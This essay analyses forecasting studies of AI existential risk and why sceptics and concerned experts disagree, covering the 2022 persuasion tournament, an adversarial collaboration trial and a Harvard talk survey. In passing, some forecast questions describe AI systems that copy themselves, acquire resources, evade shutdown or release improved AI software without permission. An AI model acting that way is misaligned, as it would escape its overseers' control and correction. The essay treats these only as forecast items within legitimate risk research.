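Six questions were uninformative for the median member of each camp. One was about 4% economic growth in the US, which many participants considered irrelevant to AI risk.

In another question, on the politicisation of AI, participants forecast whether the shares of Democrats and Republicans who considered AI a top priority would differ by a factor of at least two in 2030. Both camps gave this a 20% chance. Three of the five concerned participants who answered and nine of the 11 sceptics said the result wouldn't affect their estimates.

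They had only ten minutes and left no detailed reasons, but the question's wording is probably the explanation. The answer would be yes if 60% of one party and 30% of the other cared about AI, and also if the figures were 10% and 5%. A country with the first set of figures might pass strict laws, while one with the second might ignore the subject. Politicisation could still matter to the risk, but the answer wouldn't show how much attention AI was getting or what politicians were doing about it.

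A camp's median can also be zero when its members are divided. Of the eight concerned participants who answered the question about lethal technology, four would have changed their estimates. The question still scored zero for the camp because the researchers took the lower of the two middle values as the median.

Economic growth mattered much more when the question was about extreme growth. The concerned camp expected to learn more from the question about a 15% jump in world output by 2070 than from any question about 2030. The 2070 question scored 8.93% of the maximum for the concerned camp and 0.02% for the sceptics. The median forecast for the chance of such growth was 43% in the concerned camp and 2% among the sceptics, and every concerned forecast was higher than every sceptical one.

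But participants disagreed about what this growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought the risk would be higher, eight thought it would be lower, and four thought it would be the same. Vincent, a concerned participant, would put the risk at 60% if the growth happened and 13.9% if it didn't, because AI that could transform the economy would have a lot in common with AI that could destroy the world. Stella, also concerned, would put the risk at 1% if the growth happened and 19.8% if it didn't, reasoning that under the question's rules, a yes would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems.

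### Longer periods and other kinds of harm

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also surveyed both camps about futures other than existential catastrophe. The survey included six bad outcomes: three kinds of extinction, the loss of at least half the population, and two kinds of very low well-being. Well-being counted as very low if people in the median country rated their lives below 4 out of 10. The median country at the time was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

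| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the report's headline comparison, a 40% chance of severe harm according to the concerned camp and 30% according to the sceptics. The sceptics' figures for the separate periods add up to 39.6%, not 30%, because medians don't have to be consistent with each other. The two camps may therefore be even closer than the headline comparison suggests, and they disagree mainly about when the harm would come.

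They also have different harms in mind, at least for this century.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI, or people using it, at least halves the population | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
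| Very low well-being because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
| Moderate well-being with powerful AI | 10% | 25.5% |
| Very high well-being with powerful AI | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but isn't widely used | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

Most of the sceptics' 7.6% consists of futures in which people survive but live badly, for example under constant surveillance. Extinction makes up a much larger share of the concerned camp's total. So part of the apparent agreement comes from adding different fears together. The survey doesn't show which harms the sceptics expected after 2100.

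The concerned camp also thought a very good future was nearly three times as likely as the sceptics did. The sceptics gave more weight to futures in which life is moderately good or people make little use of powerful AI. The two camps therefore also disagreed about how much AI will change the world, for better or worse, which the labels "concerned" and "sceptical" don't convey.

This helps explain why the camps' median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world were so far apart, at 2045 and 2450. Three sceptics answered "never". Most sceptics expected AI to surpass humans at most cognitive work this century, but thought the remaining tasks might take much longer, as they have for self-driving cars. They also expected robots to develop more slowly than software, and thought AI might run short of useful training data. Two said they would change their views about progress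 if AI could learn from sensory data much as humans do.

### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. One is that the two sides hadn't engaged enough to understand each other. At the end of the trial, each participant listed the three best arguments for each side, and the two camps' lists largely matched. Both camps listed the sceptics' arguments that extinction needs many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that the evidence is mostly theoretical. They also listed the concerned camp's arguments that progress is fast, that alignment is unsolved and that developers have incentives to be careless. But the sceptics often included caution in the face of the unknown among the concerned camp's best arguments, while the concerned participants rarely did.

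The report's summary calls this moderate evidence against the explanation, while its conclusion calls it strong. "Moderate" is fairer, because people can repeat an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants in both camps complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The concerned camp also spent far less time on the project. But lack of exposure can no longer explain a gap this large.

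Different expectations about the years before 2030 explain only a little of the disagreement. Although the camps gave very different chances to many events, no single question was likely to close more than about 5% of the median pair's gap. The researchers suggest that people who disagree a lot probably won't find one question that greatly reduces their disagreement, since they would already disagree less if it existed. This isn't logically necessary, because Ana and Ben could disagree by a factor of more than two and still have one question that would settle everything. The participants didn't find such a question about the next seven years.

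There is better evidence that the camps disagree because they have different expectations about the longer term. Their survey answers were similar on severe harm over 1,000 years but very different on harm before 2100. The researchers identified four sources of disagreement from the discussions: how soon AI will far surpass humans at everything that matters, how often it will develop goals that lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain hard, and how well society will respond.

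The difficulty of killing everyone can't explain most of the gap. When participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were 32% and 1%. These are much closer than their estimates of existential catastrophe, but still far apart, even though this event could leave up to 3 billion people alive.

The last explanation is that the camps have different worldviews, which lead them to disagree about much more than AI. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans arrived, and doubted that ordinary historical comparisons would help much.

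In one call, Wesley, a concerned participant, asked whether Blake doubted that a dangerously capable AI would arrive this century, or thought that it would be harmless if it did. Blake wouldn't rule out its arrival or the harm it might do, thought today's safeguards looked inadequate and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how this led to a risk of about one in a thousand. Blake replied that the world was complex, that people were diverse and hard to kill, and that 2100 was very soon. Wesley asked why complexity would lower the risk, since unforeseen events could be bad as well as good. They ended the call without finding a crux, and Wesley thought forecasts couldn't resolve most of their disagreements.

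The call is good evidence that people can disagree about where to start as well as about facts. But it could also show that the participants hadn't broken the question down enough. Three steps with a 10% chance each would give Blake's estimate of one in a thousand. If Blake had put a number on each of Carlsmith's premises during the call, they could have checked whether the low estimate came from particular steps or from a general feeling that disasters rarely happen.

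The researchers didn't measure worldviews directly, and say a detailed analysis was beyond the project's scope. Their evidence comes mostly from participants' comments and from how little each camp trusted the other's experts. They suggest running a similar trial on another subject. The case for this explanation would be stronger if people who distrust long theoretical arguments about AI also distrusted them about, say, economics.

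### What the design leaves uncertain

The trial can't separate a person's view of AI from their profession, because nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants worked in or close to AI. The sceptics may distrust theoretical arguments because of their experience as forecasters, or because people inclined to distrust such arguments become good forecasters. The sceptics were also more punctual than the concerned participants and spent longer on each question, so the researchers wondered whether personality contributed to the disagreement.

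The participants weren't typical members of either profession, because the researchers chose them for disagreeing strongly and for being good at discussion. Each camp had only 11 people, and as few as five concerned participants answered some of the quick questions, so one person's absence might have changed the median on those questions. No comparison group followed the news for two months without joining the debate, so nobody can say how much estimates would have moved anyway.

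The trial shows that no single question about 2030 explained much of the gap. It doesn't show how much all 36 of them (leaving out the one about growth up to 2070) could explain together, because participants never gave a risk estimate for several events happening together. Some superforecasters later did so in the conditional trees study.

Calculating the risk if an event doesn't happen can also magnify small errors. Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 20%, considers an event 80% likely, and puts the risk at 21% if it happens. The branch rule then implies a risk of 16% if it doesn't. If the person had written 22% instead of 21%, the implied risk would have been 12%, four points lower.

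The trial already gives some reason to doubt the participants' predictions of their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates. Yet during the trial, one of them cut an estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because of growing public concern and a better chance of a slowdown, before governments had passed any of the laws in question. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this inconsistent. The person may have been reacting to a broad change in attitudes that no question about a specific policy would capture. If so, the largest change of mind in the concerned camp came from something that wasn't on the list of cruxes.

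## What other exercises did to people's estimates

The concerned participant whose estimate fell from 60% to 30% during the trial might have made the same change just from reading the news. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that didn't take part, as well as estimates from before and after the exercise and people's reasons for any change. They also need to ask again months later, in case people drift back to their earlier estimates.

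No exercise on AI risk described here meets all of these standards, and most meet only one or two.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI, and the others in nuclear war, biology, climate or long-run risks in general. According to the call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, teams would write explanations to persuade others.

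Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers then put the two groups together in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's summary of the arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts along the way.

The Forecasting Research Institute offered prizes for good written explanations. It scored forecasts for 2030 on accuracy but couldn't do that for 2050 or 2100, so for those years it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what other experts and superforecasters will say and earn more if they predict well. A post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar gives the following medians for AI.

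| AI causes... | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| a fall in the population to below 5,000 | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of extinction risk was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The relative gap was widest for the near future, when both groups thought the risk would be tiny.

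The full report on the tournament, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), found "minimal convergence of beliefs", with the largest disagreement about AI. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, writes in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that AI experts and superforecasters converged a little on AI risk, even though the superforecasters became more sceptical during the discussions and so moved away from the experts. The gap could have narrowed only if the experts lowered their estimates by more than the superforecasters did.

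The superforecasters' views on spending moved the same way. Before the tournament, they would have given AI the largest share of a hypothetical $50 billion for preventing catastrophes. Afterwards, they gave the largest share to nuclear war. Although their estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold, both groups still put AI first when deciding where to send an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers.

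The groups converged much more on how much computing the most expensive AI experiment would use. During the tournament, the experts' forecast of its cost fell from $10 billion to $180 million, close to what the sceptics expected for 2030. By the following year, McCluskey had seen an estimate of up to $150 million for a single planned model, so the experts had probably been persuaded to give up a better forecast.

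The tournament collected estimates from before and after the discussions, along with many written reasons. Everyone went through the same four stages, so there was no comparison group. That matters less because few people changed their estimates, although the news and the arguments could have had opposite effects that cancelled out.

### Why the tournament persuaded so few people

Critics have mostly blamed shallow engagement. McCluskey thought the participants spread their efforts across too many subjects. There were 59 questions, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. McCluskey would rather have discussed a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but McCluskey thought the discussions had little more to offer after a couple of weeks. Other participants recalled losing motivation,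 and one pointed out that they had worked for months before experts and superforecasters could talk to each other.

About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Yet McCluskey counts forecasts of AI extinction from 71 experts, so some of the experts' estimates probably came from people who left before the other side could persuade them.

McCluskey also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though each participant could see only a small fraction of the others. A sceptical participant complained that the worried camp's grasp of machine learning seemed superficial. Specialists in AI gave only about a sixth of the answers to the extinction question. McCluskey suspected that this put mild peer pressure on the specialists to agree with the majority.

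Some people did change their minds. One participant doubted that an AI could ever understand causality, and McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causality. The participant then accepted that the problem might be solvable, but probably had other doubts that they didn't get to discuss. An expert who commented on McCluskey's essay reported persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions, but didn't think this had made much difference overall.

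Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, doesn't think more engagement would have produced agreement. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he points to the trial with 22 participants, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI and still barely converged. He sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have been enough. Most of the concerned participants spent less time than he says, but the trial fixed most of the faults that critics found in the tournament, and the gap remained. Limited engagement may explain why so few people changed their estimates in 2022, but not why they disagreed in the first place.

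A survey after the tournament gives a hint about what they should have discussed.

| Median risk of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, with no supposition | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| If world output in some year up to 2070 exceeds its previous peak by more than 15% | 1% | 3% | 3 |

McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement was about how powerful AI will be this century. That share depends on what "powerful" means. On a logarithmic scale, supposing AGI arrives removes only 18% of the gap, while supposing explosive growth removes half. Only 21 to 23 AI experts answered these questions, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be noise. But on either definition, a superforecaster who became certain that powerful AI was coming would still give a much lower estimate than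 the experts.

### An evening at Harvard

A single talk had more visible effects on a very different group. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the audience's estimates changed. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from academics and AI safety researchers. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

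Before and after the event, attendees answered an anonymous survey on their phones. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys.

The mean answer, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this apparent jump of 20 percentage points is mostly a result of the wide ranges. Twenty-nine people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 didn't change their answer.

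| How much people had heard about AI risk | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing at all.) People who knew the subject changed their estimates little, and the only self-described experts who changed theirs lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate counterarguments such as the one about language models, but only two people lowered their estimates.

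The pattern across the other groups is stronger, but the researchers asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People who learned a lot from the talk may have concluded that they had known little beforehand, and people who heard nothing new may have concluded the opposite. Asking in the first survey would have ruled this out.

People's confidence in their estimates also rose, most of all among those who had heard only a little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But a well-delivered talk can make listeners more confident whether or not it gives them good reasons, so the rise in confidence doesn't show much about why their estimates changed.

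By the study's calculation, the results are 3,734 times as likely if upward moves were more common than downward ones as they would be if both were equally common, so chance is a poor explanation. Social pressure is a better one, since people had just spent an hour listening to a speaker who wanted higher estimates and who also co-wrote the study. There was no comparison group, and nobody asked people why they had changed their estimates or asked for their estimates again later.

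Two earlier studies had some of what the Harvard study lacked. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had a comparison group, and Gates followed up the interviews months later but did not record probabilities before and after. A better version of the Harvard study would randomly assign people to this talk or to one on an unrelated subject, then survey both groups that night and three months later.

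### What happens in other sciences

It would be unfair to expect more agreement about AI risk than scientists reach in their own fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked all 87 participants in 18 adversarial collaborations how the work had gone, and 29 people from 13 of the projects replied. The projects included experiments on goal-setting, memory, political prejudice and how people weigh losses against gains.

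Of the 29 respondents, 10 (34%) reported that beliefs had been updated, 7 (24%) reported no updating, and 12 (41%) gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated. Many of the complicated answers described learning when each theory held. One respondent objected to the question, arguing that scientists' prior beliefs don't matter to science.

Even 34% may be too high, because the survey asked whether "either of you" had shifted, and a yes could mean that only the opponent had. Respondents who reported a change told Isch and colleagues either that both sides had moved about equally or that the other side had come closer to them. Five complained that their opponents hadn't moved enough, and nobody thought the results had favoured the opponent.

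All the respondents came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, and nobody measured their beliefs at the start. The people whose theories did worst may also have been the least keen to respond. So the survey gives a rough baseline, and it probably makes adversarial collaboration look more persuasive than it is.

The opponents in these projects had a big advantage over the camps in the AI debate because they could run an experiment and see the result. Even so, most of them didn't plainly say that anyone had updated. The participants in the 2022 tournament had only arguments to go on, and their main question won't resolve until 2100.

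Of the 29 researchers, 27 still said they would use the method again, 9 of them with conditions such as a careful choice of opponent. Most thought the work was better than their usual research, and none thought it was worse. One team discovered that one of its own analytical decisions had partly caused the contradiction it had set out to explain. A collaboration can show why two groups disagree even if neither gives up its theory, and that explanation is most of what someone looking for cruxes wants.

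### Using AI to design the decisive test

Designing an experiment that both sides accept takes a lot of time, and language models can do some of the work. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used them in a dispute among psychologists. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a group of pictures, and the two camps disagreed about whether they do so more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the local population.

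1. Language models extracted each camp's claims from its writing and organised them.
2. The researchers used this to identify the central disagreements.
3. The models drafted experiments that could test the competing claims.
4. The human collaborators refined the drafts into two experiments and registered their plans in advance. The experiments varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnicity of the participants' communities.

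People overestimated the share of minority faces, and they overestimated it more when those faces also belonged to a local minority. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

Mellers and colleagues used models to extract and compare claims, much as Koçak and colleagues did with podcast transcripts. But here the researchers could correct the models' account of their views, and the process ended in data instead of a list of disagreements. Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their method with ordinary adversarial collaboration, so nobody knows how much the AI contributed to the convergence. They also suggest that a model can make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. That might be harder in a dispute about AI, where a sceptic and a worrier could each have reasons to distrust a company's model.

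The dispute was also unusually easy to test, since an experiment could measure the disputed effect within months. The nearest equivalents in the AI debate are narrow cruxes like the one Mei and Jonas reached, about whether AI systems can tell tests from real use. Two camps could have a model draft experiments on that question, and the results might well bring them closer to agreement on it, but their estimates of extinction risk would change only to the extent that those estimates depend on the answer.

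### Newcomers and people with settled views

The Harvard results suggest that newcomers' estimates are much easier to change than those of people who already know the subject. People who know the subject may have already taken the arguments into account, so this needn't mean they are stubborn. Suppose an argument is strong enough to double the odds of catastrophe for anyone who hasn't heard it. A newcomer who starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, should go to 2 to 4, which is 33%. Someone who took the argument into account five years ago shouldn't change her estimate, because doubling her odds again would count the same argument twice.

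People who know little about AI risk aren't always easy to persuade, though. Many of the tournament's superforecasters seem to have been fairly new to the arguments, and on the whole they didn't become more worried. McCluskey found that many of them saw recent progress in AI as more of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments. They also remembered that other technologies, such as the internet, had increased economic growth less than people had predicted. Someone who generally doubts predictions about new technology can apply that doubt to an argument they have never heard before. The Harvard newcomers probably had no such general doubt, since they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and started with estimates about as high as everyone else's in the room.

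An event's effect therefore depends on whether people already have a settled way of thinking about such claims, as well as on how much they have read. An organiser who wants to predict that effect should ask the audience about both earlier technological forecasts and their familiarity with AI safety.

Newcomers' estimates can also change without their learning anything about AI. When the institute surveyed the public, people gave risks of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10 million, than when they answered in percentages. Estimates that depend so heavily on the question's format aren't really settled opinions, which is a reason for caution in interpreting a shift of 12 points after a talk.

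### Bias or different starting points

Karger and colleagues point out that the lack of convergence in the tournament would be puzzling if the participants were ideal reasoners weighing evidence about the future. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially about dates so distant that they did not risk being embarrassed by a poor accuracy score. In support, Karger and colleagues report that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term. These participants also overestimated other people's long-term forecasts of AI risk.

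The difference between short-term and long-term forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because we should also expect it from someone who thinks that present systems are fairly safe and that far more capable ones won't be. Overestimating other people's forecasts is harder to excuse, because it is a mistake whatever the true risk is. But someone whose friends are all worried about AI could misjudge what strangers think and still be right about the risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

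The reciprocal scores raise the same problem. The five AI experts who best predicted others' forecasts had a median extinction estimate of 0.24%, far below the 3% for all AI experts. This might mean that better judges of evidence are less worried, but superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with each other. The two groups predicted experts' views about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate so far, so their track records don't settle the matter either.

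People can also reason perfectly and stay far apart. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) and a worrier puts it at 25% (1 to 3). If they agree that some new evidence triples the odds, the sceptic moves to 0.3% and the worrier to 50%, so the gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to about 50. The sceptic would need evidence that multiplied the odds by 333 to reach the worrier's original estimate.

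The starting points can still be criticised. The sceptic may have arrived at 0.1% from the record of failed predictions of doom, and the worrier may have started from what humans did to other large animals. They could argue about which comparison is better. But if they spend two months exchanging arguments about alignment and never discuss their starting points, it isn't surprising that their estimates barely change.

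Isch and colleagues' respondents recommended writing down beliefs and conditional beliefs before the results come in, which would help to tell bias from different starting points. The trial's participants have already done this. In 2023, the median sceptic predicted a tenfold rise in their own estimate if evaluators found that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. If evaluators report that and the sceptics' estimates don't rise, the sceptics will have misjudged their own reactions, learned something else that reassured them, or found a reason not to count evidence they had agreed to count. A low starting point won't explain the lack of change, because the sceptics allowed for their starting point when they made the prediction.

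## Testing whether the disagreement comes down to a few cruxes

A sceptic whose estimate rises tenfold, as predicted, will still be at only about 1%, while the median concerned participant expected to be at 25% after the same finding. Something else must account for most of the gap, and there are two main possible explanations.

The few-cruxes hypothesis is that the gap between the two sides would shrink by more than half if they agreed on a short list of propositions, say five or fewer. The common-habit hypothesis is that the gap comes from general habits of judgement that affect people's answers to almost every proposition. These include how far they trust a theory with several steps, how quickly they expect the world to change and which precedents they start from. If so, agreeing on one proposition would leave the habits in place, and they would still affect people's answers to the others.

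Both camps in the 22-person trial accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that the camps disagreed about which claim was extraordinary: that AI will wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or that humans will survive alongside something smarter than they are. People will demand stronger evidence for every step towards the claim they find extraordinary.

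The analysis of podcast transcripts found 12,761 root disagreements about existential risk, but we can't tell from the count whether they have thousands of sources or only one.

### Why the 5% result fits both hypotheses

The best question in the trial would close about 5% of the median pair's gap, which is what each crux would close if the gap came from 20 independent cruxes of equal weight. At the end of the trial, the median estimate was 20% in the concerned camp and 0.12% among the sceptics, so their odds differed by a factor of 208. Each crux would contribute a factor of about 1.3 (the twentieth root of 208). Settling one in the concerned camp's favour would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to 0.16%, and settling all 20 that way would raise it to 20%.

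A single hidden factor could produce the same figure. Suppose two people differ only in how quickly they expect AI to change the world, and each answer is weak evidence of the true pace. If the first answer closes 5% of the gap between them, n equally informative answers will close n / (n + 19) of it. This assumes that the two people's estimates are normal distributions with the same variance but different means, and that the errors in the answers are independent. If all the answers provide the same information, the later ones won't narrow the gap further.

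| Answers known | Gap closed by independent cruxes | Gap closed by separate signs of one factor | Gap closed by signs that repeat each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 25% | 21% | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 34% | 5% |
| 20 | 100% | 51% | 5% |

Since the first row is the same in every column, a result about a single question can't show which column is right. Even five questions might not be enough, because ordinary errors in people's forecasts could hide the difference between 25% and 21%. People might not converge at all if a habit also affects how they interpret the answers.

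Pairs also differed widely, which the 5% figure doesn't show. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, put the chance of a yes to the question about evaluators at 55%, while Flint, a sceptic at 1.1%, put it at 1%. By the trial's measure, the answer should close 23% of their gap. Pascal thought it 75% likely that AI would write and release better AI software without permission, and Ash thought it 10% likely. The answer to that question should close 22% of their gap. Five independent questions as good as these would settle either dispute, though nobody knows whether either pair has five. The few-cruxes hypothesis could therefore be true of only some pairs.

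### Data that would separate them

The most direct evidence would come from joint conditional forecasts, which are conditional on the answers to several questions at once. Superforecasters made such forecasts for four questions in the conditional trees study. With 20 questions, people would need to consider only a few combinations of answers: all alarming, all reassuring, and several random mixtures. If the two sides' estimates nearly match in every case, the list contains their cruxes. Removing questions one at a time would then show whether a handful of them account for most of the disagreement. If the estimates stay far apart, either the list omits something important or the two sides interpret the same facts differently.

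An easier version is to ask Blake, the sceptic in the trial's median pair, to imagine agreeing with Yael's forecast on every question. The questions explain most of the disagreement if Blake's estimate would then rise from 0.2% to 15%, but not if it would rise only to 0.5%.

Correlations between answers would also help. If a habit affects everything, people who give unusually high figures on one question should do the same on logically unrelated questions. Anyone can check this, because the Forecasting Research Institute's public data and code package, *adversarial-collab*, includes each trial participant's conditional forecasts. But the researchers chose participants from opposite ends of the debate, so answers to almost any two questions that matter to the risk will correlate across the full group. It is safer to look within each camp, though with 11 people a correlation must be above about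 0.6 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

Rosenberg and colleagues charted how the evaluators' finding would affect each of the 121 pairs. Clusters of pairs should converge, many pairs should stay as far apart as before, and a few should move further apart. If the same people kept converging across different questions, that might reveal an underlying difference in how they think, but the researchers had only begun to look for such patterns.

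Even a strong correlation can have two explanations. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, people who saw AI as a tool also tended to think that humans could switch it off. A general expectation that technology stays under control could explain both answers. So could the single belief that AI will have no goals, since it would then have no reason to resist being switched off. Asking the same people about other subjects, such as when fusion power will supply a tenth of some country's electricity, would help to separate these explanations. Beliefs about whether AI will have goals have little bearing on fusion, but a habit of expecting slow change should affect answers about both fusion and AI.

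If there were only one habit, people should also fall in roughly the same order on every question. Bristow and colleagues argue that views on AI vary along many lines, including whether open-source models will be dangerous and how much control people have over the direction of technology. Yet they also suggest that many disputes over urgency, funding and regulation share one source, which is how likely people think AI that nobody can control is.

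The remaining test is whether people who agree on everything they can observe still disagree about the risk. Researchers have to run it carefully, because two people can agree on each question separately but disagree about how the answers are related.

### When people think in different basic concepts

Molly Hickman and Rajashree Agrawal (2025) argue in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* that people often disagree because they think in different basic concepts, or "primitives". In their example, Arjun applies one concept of institutional competence to every crisis, while Bernice thinks separately about how well a government would handle each one. Arjun therefore sees questions about two different crises as almost the same question, but Bernice needs the answers to both.

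In the earlier example, a catastrophe requires four failures in a row, each with a 50% chance. The chance of all four was 33% if they shared a common cause and 6% if they didn't. Arjun would say 33%, because he thinks institutional competence affects every failure, and Bernice would say 6%. If a survey covered each failure separately, they would give the same answers.

Arjun and Bernice disagree only about whether the four failures have a common cause. Conditional forecasts on a shared tree of questions would show that they disagree, but the results would look like four disagreements, one about the consequences of each failure. After learning that any one failure had happened, Arjun would put the chance of catastrophe at 66% and Bernice would put it at 12.5%.

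Hickman and Agrawal suggest that each person draw their own tree and then make forecasts on the other's. Arjun's tree would include the question of whether institutions are generally competent, and Bernice's would not. If Bernice said the answer would hardly change her forecast for any of the failures, they would have found their disagreement. Or she might decide Arjun had noticed something she had missed, and add the question to her tree.

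The two camps in the trial might have drawn very different trees if they had chosen their own questions. Teshi, a concerned participant, observed that sceptics tended to list everything that had to go wrong for humans to go extinct (a style Teshi called "default-success"), while concerned participants listed everything that had to go right for humans to survive ("default-failure"). Because the trial gave both camps the same questions, it may have missed some of what separated them. A simple test would have been to ask Blake to fill in a list of conditions for survival and Yael to fill in a list of conditions for extinction.

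One problem with exchanging trees is that someone can put a number on a concept they consider meaningless, which makes the number meaningless too. There is also little evidence about how well exchanging trees works. Hickman and Agrawal report a small test at a 2023 forecasting event, but it compared ways of writing crux questions, not ways of exchanging trees. Half the participants wrote questions and the other half judged them by making forecasts, without knowing which questions a language model had written. On average, the model's questions were more informative than the people's, which suggests that a model could help draft the trees.

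A real dispute shows the kind of confusion the exchange might prevent. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research and rapidly becoming superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the same month, instead compares AI to electricity and the internet. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who had worked on *AI 2027*, replied that there was no evolutionary pressure for humans to become as good at forecasting as anything could be.

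Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answered that human ability depends on people's tools, including AI, as well as their biology. Even after reading Alexander's reply several times, they found it hard to tell where they agreed and disagreed with him. If asked whether AI will beat humans at forecasting by 2030, the two sides might give opposite answers while expecting the same scores, because one is imagining unaided humans and the other a team with good software.

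### What opposed authors could agree on

The same dispute led to the most detailed attempt to state where the two sides agree. In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen (who had worked on *AI 2027*) and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. Participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which the two sides revised until it represented their views and published that November (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, 2025).

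Five of its 11 points are mainly about what will happen, and the other six are mainly about policy. Both sides expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but thought it might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems, and that a secret, rapid rise in AI's abilities would be dangerous. They also agreed that "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply, probably wouldn't arrive before 2029.

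This is weaker evidence against near-term cruxes than it looks, because "probably" allows for a lot of disagreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Larsen, who signed for the *AI 2027* side, accepted the last forecast "only barely". Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, two to four years later than when they published the scenario. Kapoor and Narayanan didn't expect it any time soon. Suppose, for illustration, that one person gives it a 45% chance of arriving before 2029 and another gives it 2%. Both can sign a statement that it probably won't, yet if it did arrive, the evidence would favour the first person's view by more than 20 to 1. The workshop looked for strongly held disagreements, so it could easily have missed a difference like this. Writing a probability next to each shared forecast would have revealed it.

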